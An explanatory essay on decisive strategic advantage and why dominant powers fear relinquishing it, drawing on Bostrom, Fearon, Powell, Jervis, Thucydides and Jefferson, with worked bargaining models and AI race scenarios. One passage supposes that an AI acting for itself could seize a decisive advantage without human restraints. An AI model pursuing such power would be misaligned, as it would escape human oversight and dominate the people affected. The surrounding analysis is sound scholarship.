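# Can a dominant power safely give up its advantage? Arms races, decisive superiority and the historical record

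## What is a decisive advantage, and what would it mean to give it up?

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. No state has clearly held one over the whole world, but some have come close enough that their governments considered what to do with it. People who study war or artificial intelligence (AI) still disagree about whether a power in that position could safely give up its advantage.

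The United States faced something like this choice in 1945. It alone had atomic bombs, and nobody knew how long that would last. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.) A government in this position can use the weapon, or threaten to use it, to settle its disputes while it still has the advantage. It can keep the weapon and hope that its rivals accept being at its mercy. It can share the weapon with a rival or with a body run by several states, or it can scrap the weapon and trust that no one else builds one. All of these options are dangerous. Using the weapon may mean mass killing. Keeping it gives every rival a reason to build one too, or to attack before the gap widens. Sharing it arms a possible enemy, and scrapping it gives the advantage to any country that builds one anyway.

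The question is much older than the atomic bomb. In Thucydides' history, Pericles warns the Athenians that their empire has become unsafe to let go. The atomic age revived the problem, and it came up again in the 1980s and 1990s in the debate over molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of things atom by atom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists both AI and molecular nanotechnology as breakthroughs that might give a single agency a decisive lead. Most of the discussion since then has been about AI.

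### When an advantage is decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom used it to describe a project far enough ahead of the others, in technology and whatever else counts, to take complete control of the world. This standard is very high, and it changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating others may take far more than being able to destroy them.

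Bostrom treated having a decisive advantage and using it as separate questions. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blogger who writes as pimpale objects that a capability its owner would never use can hardly count as one. On pimpale's definition, the holder must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The example is a germ that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might find acceptable and a democracy would not. That is a fair point about which threats to take seriously, but Bostrom's separation works better for the question of giving an advantage up. Rivals can sometimes count a state's missiles, but they cannot see whether it is willing to use them, and that willingness can change at the next election. Even if a state sincerely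 means no harm, its neighbours still face the risk that it will use its advantage.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives a state a negligible chance of failing, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets it succeed with negligible losses. A country that was sure to defeat a nuclear rival but might lose two cities in the process would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and it would have good reason not to attack.

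Most leads fall well short of either. For the six strategic Cold War technologies listed in Bostrom's book, the gap between the leader and the next country ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about sixty, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suspect that being one step ahead would not be enough in AI either. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two broad patterns. In one, imitation and the slowness of building up capital eroded the early lead. In the other, better technology led to wider use, which brought in experience and money for the next round, and a modest lead grew until the follower could no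 longer contest it. Sytsma's subject is economic weight, which does not automatically turn into military power, but the same test applies to military leads, because the holder of a decisive advantage can keep its lead from closing the way ordinary leads tend to.

A temporary monopoly on a weapon becomes a decisive advantage only if the holder can use the time to stop anyone else from getting the weapon. Hegemony is a looser condition, in which the strongest state shapes many of the rules but other states keep their own armies and can refuse its demands.

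Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control basic matters such as taxation and territory. A decisive advantage is a capacity that its holder could use to build a singleton, but there are gentler routes to one. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A singleton could end arms races. Its drawback is that, unlike an ordinary state, it has no neighbours that could overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants if it went bad.

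Between nuclear powers, much depends on which could still retaliate after being attacked. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's means of retaliation, and a second strike is the retaliation that survives it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) explained why the number of weapons a country has is a poor guide to its ability to retaliate. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack America. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack was about one in a million.

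Surviving, moreover, is one hurdle among six. In Wohlstetter's account a retaliatory force must

- operate in peacetime for years, safely and within a budget
- survive the attack
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
- get through the enemy's fighters and missiles
- destroy targets that the enemy may have dispersed, sheltered or evacuated.

An attacker can concentrate on whichever of these is weakest. Two countries with equal arsenals may therefore be very unequal if one could disarm the other by surprise, and a country with far fewer weapons may be safe from domination if enough of them would reach their targets.

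To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state has to prevent or weaken its retaliation. It might destroy the weapons (a counterforce strike) or kill the leaders who would order their use (a decapitation strike). It might also limit the damage with missile defences and shelters, which is why purely defensive equipment can alarm a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below what the attacker considers disastrous. They think it is far from clear that AI could achieve this. They also think that whether it could may not matter much to the danger of war, since a rival government will act on what it fears.

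### Why a holder might not use it

Bostrom gave several reasons why a human organisation might leave a decisive advantage unused, and they are of unequal strength.

People seldom risk everything they have to get more. Few would bet all their savings on a coin toss that might double them, and a state will not usually risk its whole territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Both are roughly break-even bets, so refusing them takes only a little caution, and better odds would tempt more governments. Organisations also do not always try to get as much as they can. They may settle for good enough, treat certain acts as forbidden whatever the payoff, or act out a role they believe is theirs. Uncertainty also discourages such gambles. Successful revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised, and a bid for world domination would be unprecedented and perhaps irreversible.

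Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If a hundred people jointly control the advantage, sixty of them could seize power and shut out the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out fifteen more. Anyone who sees that they could be shut out later has a reason to defend the existing rules.

Cost is probably the strongest of Bostrom's reasons, and I would not be the only reader to find it the least dependable.

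The deterrents to using an advantage weaken as the advantage grows. Conquest by atomic bombing would have been monstrous even against a country with no bombs of its own. Bostrom contrasts this with a lead so great that one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button, hurting nobody and damaging almost nothing. Delaney mentions deterrents that might remain even then, such as lost trade and the diversion of resources from a booming economy, but these are much milder than a nuclear war. Bostrom concluded that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely to use its advantage. An AI acting on its own behalf might lack the restraints that humans have, with no factions to fear and perhaps no aversion to risk.

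Rivals can take only limited comfort from such a list, because every item on it describes a tendency, and they have to plan for a government that turns out to be an exception.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States have to plan for it because no authority above them can settle their disputes or enforce their promises. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The word does not imply chaos, and states often keep orderly relations without a common ruler.

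In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described how groups living in anarchy, without a higher unity, worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. They acquire power to escape that danger, which makes the others less secure. The others then prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when nobody wants conquest. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff of 1950 as an extreme case of a predicament as old as human society.

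Some scholars deny that anarchy has to work this way. Alexander Wendt replied that "anarchy is what states make of it". He argued that states learned through practice to rely only on themselves, and that they could come to treat one another's security as part of their own. Trust could then grow, but this argument is less useful to a government that must decide this year what to do about a rival it does not trust.

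The prospect of a decisive advantage sharpens the dilemma because a state that falls behind might never get the chance to catch up, as it could hope to in an ordinary arms race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state that gained such an advantage through superintelligence could move world politics from anarchy to hierarchy. The winner would escape Herz's circle, and everyone else would live under the domination they had armed themselves to avoid.

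### Ways of giving it up

Relinquishment means giving up an advantage by slowing, capping, sharing, destroying or jointly controlling what it depends on, or by making a binding commitment not to use it. A state can take some of these steps alone, and some are easier to reverse than others.

| Form | What the holder does | Can it act alone? | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or cap | Stops short of decisive superiority | Yes, or by mutual agreement | Usually, by starting again, though rivals may have passed it |
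| Share | Gives others the weapon or the knowledge behind it | Yes, or in exchange for something | Hardly, since others keep what they have learned |
| Destroy | Scraps weapons, factories or materials | Yes, or by mutual agreement | In part, since the know-how survives |
| Joint control | Places the weapon under a body that several states run | No | Depends on who physically holds it |
| Renounce use | Keeps the weapon and promises not to threaten others' survival with it | Yes, or by mutual pledge | At once |
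| Foreclose use | Keeps the capability but makes that use very hard or impossible | Yes, or by mutual agreement | With difficulty, if the method works |

Joint control may transfer an advantage without ending it. pimpale gives the example of an enforceable treaty, with strong punishments for countries that defect, that creates a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The project's collective leadership would hold a decisive advantage. A country's vote in the project would then determine whether it had given up power or gained a share in it.

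Patell and Guest concentrate on the forms that leave the capability in place. They define "restraint" as a state's decision not to threaten the survival of others even if it gains the means to do so. They distinguish this from never acquiring the means, either by preserving a balance of capabilities or by not building superintelligence. Their "foreclosure guarantee" goes further than a promise by removing the option. Delaney outlines something similar, in which the United States could write into the specifications of its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. Delaney adds that the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

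A state can take a one-sided step without negotiating, but it then depends on what others choose to do. A reciprocal deal reduces that dependence, but it requires verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Each side also has to worry about breakout, in which the other quickly rebuilds a forbidden capability, openly or in secret.

The leader wants to be able to reverse any steps it takes to give up its advantage if a rival cheats, but the rival wants those steps to be irreversible, because a promise that the leader could easily withdraw would not protect it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. However, Patell and Guest note that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they would catch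 up in AI or gain some other strength, and in that case they would need assurance only until the balance had changed.

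## Why might a power be afraid to give up its dominance?

By the summer of 430 BC the Spartans had twice invaded the country around Athens, plague had broken out in the city, and many Athenians wanted peace. Pericles told them they could no longer choose a quiet life. In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides, the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), Pericles admits that the empire is a kind of tyranny: "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe". He also reminds the Athenians how much hatred they have earned by ruling the empire.

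Thomas Jefferson said much the same about American slavery. In an April 1820 letter to the politician John Holmes about the dispute over admitting Missouri as a slave state, he wrote that slaveholders had a wolf by the ear, and "we can neither hold him, nor safely let him ...". He was weighing justice against self-preservation. Berkes (2007) traces the image to the Roman biographer Suetonius, who has the emperor Tiberius complain of holding a wolf by the ears.

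Both men treated several dangers as one, though the dangers have different causes and remedies. Revenge requires people with a grievance, and the risk is greater the longer and crueler the previous rule was. A rival with no grudge may still demand more because its new strength lets it get more. Breakout involves cheating, which inspectors can help against, but they are useless against a rival that openly presses its advantage.

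A third state may also move in where the dominant power withdraws. The Athenian empire began as a league against Persia, which was still there to take advantage if Athens gave up its empire. Finally, some people at home make their living from dominance, or expect to suffer personally if it ends, and they may block a change that would benefit the country as a whole.

Theorists have given most of their attention to exploitation, because it can wreck a deal even when nobody is vengeful, dishonest or mistaken.

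### Deals without a sheriff

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war brings losses to both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer. Suppose one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. The stronger state can expect 0.6 of that value from fighting and the weaker one 0.2, so any split that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. An explanation of war therefore has to show why states fail to take one of these bargains, not just that nothing stops them from fighting.

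Fearon's answer is partly that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, and partly that they face a commitment problem, which he illustrated with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The usual hope that people who meet repeatedly will learn to cooperate fails here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next meeting.

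The same problem arises when power is shifting between two states. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger, but the rising state cannot commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. Its declining rival may therefore attack because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if, as Fearon stressed, it does not fear a future invasion. A power that gives up its dominance chooses to put itself in the declining state's position.

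Finland faced this problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands were not worth a war, but the Finns refused, largely because they did not believe Stalin would stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that the commitment problem may have contributed, since both sides were also bluffing.

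### A worked example

In a simple model, two states divide a prize of territory, trade and influence worth 1 each year. The dominant state takes 0.9 but spends 0.2 on the forces that keep it dominant, so it nets 0.7. The rival gets 0.1. If the dominant state disarmed to parity, and parity cost nothing to maintain, the 0.2 would be free for other uses. A split of 0.75 to 0.25 would then leave both better off.

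Once the holder has disarmed, however, the rival is its equal and can insist on half. The rival promised to accept 0.25, but it faces no penalty for breaking that promise. The holder foresees this and keeps its weapons, because doing so leaves it with 0.7 rather than 0.5.

| | Holder gets | Rival gets | Cost of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder stays dominant | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Holder disarms and the rival keeps its word | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
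| Holder disarms and the rival insists on half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The holder's refusal is rational if it considers only its own interests. But someone who cared equally about both populations would prefer even the broken deal to dominance, because that deal wastes nothing and leaves the rival five times as well off as before.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition for bargains of this kind to fail. They break down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the prize after each side has taken what it could secure alone. For states that care about next year nearly as much as this one, the condition in the example is

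(0.5 − 0.1) > 1 − (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.4 > 0.2.

The left side is the increase in what the rival can insist on, and the right side is the surplus. Powell was writing about war, and showed that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory can all start this way. The same calculation applies here, although the dominant power's alternative to a deal is to stay dominant instead of going to war.

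**An outside guarantee.** If a third party could hold the rival to its 0.25, the holder would get 0.75 and accept. Real guarantees are doubtful, so suppose that this one works with probability *q* and that the rival takes half if it fails. The holder then expects 0.75*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.7 only if *q* is above 0.8. If failure also brought revenge, and left the holder with 0.2 instead of 0.5, *q* would have to be above 0.91. A holder that expects revenge therefore needs a much more reliable guarantor. It may struggle to find one, because an outsider strong enough to restrain the rival could be strong enough to threaten the holder too. (A later section takes up the devices that states have proposed for making such promises credible.)

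By moving to parity, the dominant power would lose 0.2 of the prize each year. If it values a permanent yearly income at ten times the yearly amount, that loss is worth 2 today, or two years of the prize. The rival cannot pay that much at once, so it would have to promise instalments, and the dominant power would again be relying on a promise.

The handover could be divided into forty equal steps, one a year. With each step, the rival can insist on another 0.01 a year and the holder saves 0.005 a year in upkeep, so the holder ends up 0.005 a year worse off. That loss is worth 0.05 today, and the rival can cover it from the 0.1 it already receives. Since the rival's gain from the step is worth 0.1, any payment between 0.05 and 0.1 benefits both. If the rival pays at the same time as the holder takes each step, neither side has to trust the other with much.

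Forty years is a long time, though, and some sources of power cannot be divided into small parts. Holding a mountain pass may improve a state's chances of winning far more than holding half the road leading to it. Powell calculated that such a jump must be fairly large to make war certain. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

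The forty-step example above looks safe only because it assumes that the steps stop at parity. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each year's division determines the odds in any war the next year. As long as small transfers change those odds only slightly, the states never fight, because one demands a little territory at a time and the other finds giving it up no worse than going to war. If defenders have the advantage, the transfers stop at a rough balance. But if a little more territory makes a great difference in war, the larger state keeps gaining until it has taken nearly all of the smaller one. A power that starts handing over its advantage in small steps can therefore be ruined without a war.

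If the upkeep of dominance rises above 0.4 a year, the holder nets less than 0.5 and is better off with parity even if the rival breaks every promise. The choice then no longer depends on whether the holder trusts the rival.

Yet expensive dominance can also end in war. Suppose the dominant power has a 90% chance of destroying its rival in a war that would use up a third of the prize. Attacking then has an expected value of 0.6 of the prize, with no upkeep afterwards. If maintaining dominance takes 0.2, the power has no reason to attack, because it already keeps 0.7. If maintaining dominance takes 0.45, the power keeps only 0.45, and parity would give it 0.5, so attacking is the best of the three options.

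Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A rival that tries to make dominance unaffordable, hoping the dominant power will give it up, therefore takes a considerable risk.

### Bargaining over power itself

A dominant power may not need to disarm all the way to parity, because it can bargain over how much of its advantage to give up. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objected that most models let states bargain over the prize but not over the weapons that determine who gets it. Real states often bargain over weapons, by demilitarising border zones, as in the Rhineland in 1919, or trading missiles away, as in the Cuban crisis. When Chadefaux let two states bargain over both the prize and the weapons, they never went to war in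 the basic model, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the example, the holder might cut its upkeep to 0.05 and remain strong enough to insist on 0.8. It would net 0.75 and the rival would get 0.2, so both would gain, and the deal would need no promise because the holder could still enforce it. This works only if the first cuts save a lot of money and sacrifice little leverage. If leverage falls in proportion to upkeep, the holder loses twice as much as it saves with every cut. The rival could help by limiting its own forces, so that the holder needed a smaller force to keep its leverage.

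Chadefaux accepted that commitment problems can be real. He named three things that can make bargaining over power impractical: third parties, domestic politics, and problems of fungibility, which arise when strength is hard to separate from things that people value for their own sake. Third parties are the most serious problem for the solution above. Two states can agree on a ratio of forces, but if a neighbour outside the agreement starts to arm, the dominant power must either break the ratio or fall behind the neighbour. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's strength, but breakout is a danger precisely when they lack that knowledge.

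### Obstacles at home

So far we have treated each state as if it had a single interest. But the 0.2 that the holder spends on dominance is income for officers, arms makers and colonial officials, even though it is a waste for the country as a whole.

A government may have even more to lose. Powell sketched a model in which a ruling faction prefers war to a good settlement because victory would help it stay in office, and the same reasoning applies to dominance. Suppose a faction keeps four-fifths of the country's net gains if it is in office and one-fifth if it is not. It has a 90 per cent chance of remaining in power if the country stays dominant, and a 50 per cent chance if the country gives up its dominance. Dominance is then worth about 0.52 to the faction, while the deal that brings the country 0.75 is worth only 0.375 to it, even with a perfect guarantee. The faction would also reject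 a deal that gave the country the entire prize, because its own expected share would be 0.5. If the split were three-fifths and two-fifths instead, the faction would accept any deal that brought the country more than about 0.81.

Some rulers have reason to fear for their own safety if they lose power. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them afterwards. About 8 per cent of those who left by the normal rules suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those removed irregularly, usually in a coup. The danger also varies by region. In sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War, according to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), 23 per cent of deposed rulers had to go into exile, around 8 per cent went to jail, and 5 per cent died violently.

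Goemans argued that military defeat makes a coup more likely, partly because officers may want to save their careers or overturn a peace treaty. A voluntary retreat might provoke officers in the same way, although his data do not test this. He also found that German and Russian leaders fought on in the First World War after realising they were losing because they feared what would follow if they lost power. In his book on how wars end, he expected leaders to gamble on fighting on mainly in mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no share in it. He expected democracies and dictatorships to stop sooner when they were losing.

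These findings concern leaders leaving office, but a leader can give up a country's dominance and stay in office. Giving up dominance also threatens the leader's position where the government's control over its own people depends on that dominance.

Personal danger is also easier to reduce than the danger from a rival, because a government can sometimes enforce agreements at home. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, proposed that leaders will concede more for peace when losing office is less punishing, and their model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democracy get into wars. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that in transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, outgoing dictators were less likely to be severely punished if they left behind a constitution of their own making. Some leaders shift the blame to others,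 and Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers.

Protecting leaders who leave power often comes at the expense of justice. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought until he was killed in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators suspected that Gaddafi feared prosecution by an international court. Two cases are too few to show whether that fear keeps leaders from leaving. Victims of either man might reasonably object to the terms on which Amin left.

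### How far to trust the fear

Athens took Pericles' advice and held on to its empire, but in 404 BC, with its fleet gone and its people starving, it surrendered to Sparta and gave up what remained.

By then Athens had given its enemies more to avenge. In 416 BC the Athenians had captured the small island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The historian Xenophon writes that on the night the Athenians learned their fleet was lost, they lay awake, afraid that they would suffer the same fate. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. Pericles was right that giving up the empire would be dangerous, but the danger grew while Athens kept it.

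Nobody can know what would have happened if Athens had freed its subjects in 430 BC. Thucydides blamed the defeat on later leaders who ignored Pericles' warning against new conquests, so Pericles' defenders can argue that Athens managed its empire badly. But bad management is one of the risks of keeping an empire, and when Pericles urged the Athenians to keep theirs, he described only the danger of giving it up. In the worked example, dominance is worth 0.7 while it lasts and parity is worth 0.5. If dominance might end in a defeat that leaves the holder with 0.2, the holder should prefer parity once the chance of that defeat exceeds 40 per cent.

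A dominant power may also exaggerate the revenge it would face. American slaveholders predicted a massacre if they freed the people they held. Emancipation came in 1865, after a civil war, and no such massacre followed. Much of the violence of the next few years came from white Southerners attacking freed people. Slaveholders could point to Haiti, where the new government killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804. But this happened after France had sent an army to retake the colony, and Haitians had good reason to expect a return to slavery. Such fears are hard to correct because a power that keeps its dominance can't find out whether they were justified.

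A sincere fear can also be a convenient reason not to act. Jefferson told Holmes that giving up his property in slaves would be a "bagatelle" to him if a general emancipation and expatriation could be brought about gradually. He would not endorse plans to end slavery that did not also resettle the freed people elsewhere. About a million and a half people were enslaved in the United States in 1820, and nobody had a workable plan to move them abroad, so Jefferson had little reason to expect anyone to meet his condition for acting justly.

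One way to tell whether those who hold power have a reason for keeping it or only an excuse is to see what they do about the steps they could already take. In 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian, wrote to Jefferson that he planned to free the enslaved people he had inherited, and asked Jefferson to speak out against slavery. Jefferson declined and urged Coles to stay in Virginia and keep them. Coles freed them in 1819, on the way to Illinois, and gave land to the heads of families.

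## How does fear of another's dominance start a race among several states?

A dominant power that keeps its advantage out of fear also frightens its neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain kept the world's strongest navy because it depended on imports and had an empire to protect. The same ships could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany, which also had trade and colonies to protect, built a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but that no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, agreed that the German navy was an anti-British weapon, but thought the British often forgot that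 their own navy threatened German trade.

Herz's security dilemma can draw in one state after another. Suppose state A feels exposed and adds to its forces. Its neighbour B cannot be sure of A's motives, so it arms as well. A knows that it meant no harm, so it takes B's response as a sign of hostility and arms further. C had no quarrel with either, but it now borders two states that could overrun it, alone or together. When C arms, A and B each face a second growing army, which gives each a reason to continue even if the other stops.

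Governments get drawn into arms races partly because their own good intentions seem obvious to them. In an exchange Jervis quotes from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, recalling the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

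### When reassurance can work

Whether A could have prevented the race by reassuring B depends on what each state most wants. Jervis compared two games. In Rousseau's stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and gives up on it only for fear that another will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like to take advantage of the other's restraint.

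The tables show how good each outcome is for the state choosing the row, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a state does best by holding back if its rival will too. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, the state should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and reassurance works by raising that estimate. But if being caught unarmed would mean conquest, lowering that payoff from 1 to −3, the state has to be more than 83 per cent sure. It still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and is harder to reassure only because it has more to lose, as any state does when its rival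 might gain a decisive advantage.

Jervis found that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria could not safely wait because it had strong powers all around it, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. A state that convinces its rival of its own restraint only makes exploiting it look safer. Cooperation then requires something that changes the payoffs, such as penalties, or a long series of small dealings in which cheating once gains little and puts all the later dealings at risk. (Fearon's gunslingers could not use this remedy, because the first betrayal was fatal.)

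Governments may not consider which game they are in. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

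### Telling attack from defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether weapons and policies meant for defence look different from those meant for attack.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage affects a race because it determines how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending. If fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, a $100 build-up requires a $50 response, which in turn requires a $25 response, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, each response is larger than the one before. The advantage also matters in a crisis, because a state that gains by striking first may be afraid to wait.

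| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and are tempted to strike first | The dilemma exists, but states of similar strength can be secure at the same time |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of aggressors, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and those that do give themselves away |

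Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right situation, because fortifications usually favour the defender but armies can also attack from them. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left. Its leaders had seen Bismarck win quick, easy wars by attacking and expected the next war to go the same way, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argued that if they had understood their own weapons, Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations, and even Germany, with enemies on both sides, could have protected itself with strong defences.

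Leaders' beliefs about weapons can therefore start a race even when the weapons' actual capabilities don't make one necessary. These beliefs are harder to correct when the technology is new. Chyba (2020) adds in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that states tend to assume the worst about advances they cannot see.

Attack and defence are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles before launch. Submarine-launched missiles looked more purely defensive in the 1970s, because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use against other submarines. But anti-submarine weapons also protect merchant shipping, so a state could acquire them for that purpose and still threaten its rival's ability to retaliate. Alliances can also make a state need offensive forces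 to defend others. Between the world wars, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, and it could keep that promise only by attacking Germany. An army able to do that would have endangered Germany whatever the French intended.

### Firmness or concessions

Threats will further frighten a rival that is arming out of fear, while concessions will encourage one that is arming to expand. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls these views the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both, a state brings on a war by misjudging what will make the other side comply. It wrongly expects firmness to work in the spiral model and concessions to work in the deterrence model.

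People who hold the spiral view usually cite 1914, and people who hold the deterrence view cite Hitler. Jervis accepted that British leaders, anxious not to repeat 1914, had treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. But neither case is as clear as the people who cite it suppose. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) observed that scholars still cannot be sure what Germany intended before 1914, and that Hitler's British opponents were also mistaken to think he could be stopped without a war. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought sooner and on better terms, and the war might have been shorter.

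A rival's behaviour seldom shows whether it is driven by aggression or fear. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gave the example of the missiles Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962. Historians have found that he wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes him look like an aggressor. But he seems to have cared about Berlin out of fear, because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.

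Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both states would give up expansion if they could be made safe, but nothing either can reasonably do will make the other feel safe. If each feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure, even though both want peace. Conciliating such a state can be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

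A government that cannot tell which kind of rival it has may still be able to try conciliation if it could survive being wrong. It can hold back, see what the rival does, and arm later if necessary. The prospect that the rival might gain a decisive advantage removes that margin for error, which makes the deterrence view more tempting whether or not it is correct.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who did pioneering work on weather forecasting, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, two countries have arms *x* and *y*, which change over time according to

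d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and slower the more it already has itself. The constants *k* and *l* measure the reaction to the rival's weapons, and *a* and *b* measure the burden of a country's own, which Richardson called fatigue and expense. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*, so that the burdens outweigh the reactions, and escalates without limit if *kl* is greater. Two contented countries, with negative *g* and *h*, can still get into a runaway race if they react strongly and start with enough weapons.

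Richardson tested his model on the years before 1914. The lecture notes in Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures for the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, as the model predicts for a runaway race. But there were only four points, all from one race, and Smith notes that spending can also grow this way for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from an arms industry.

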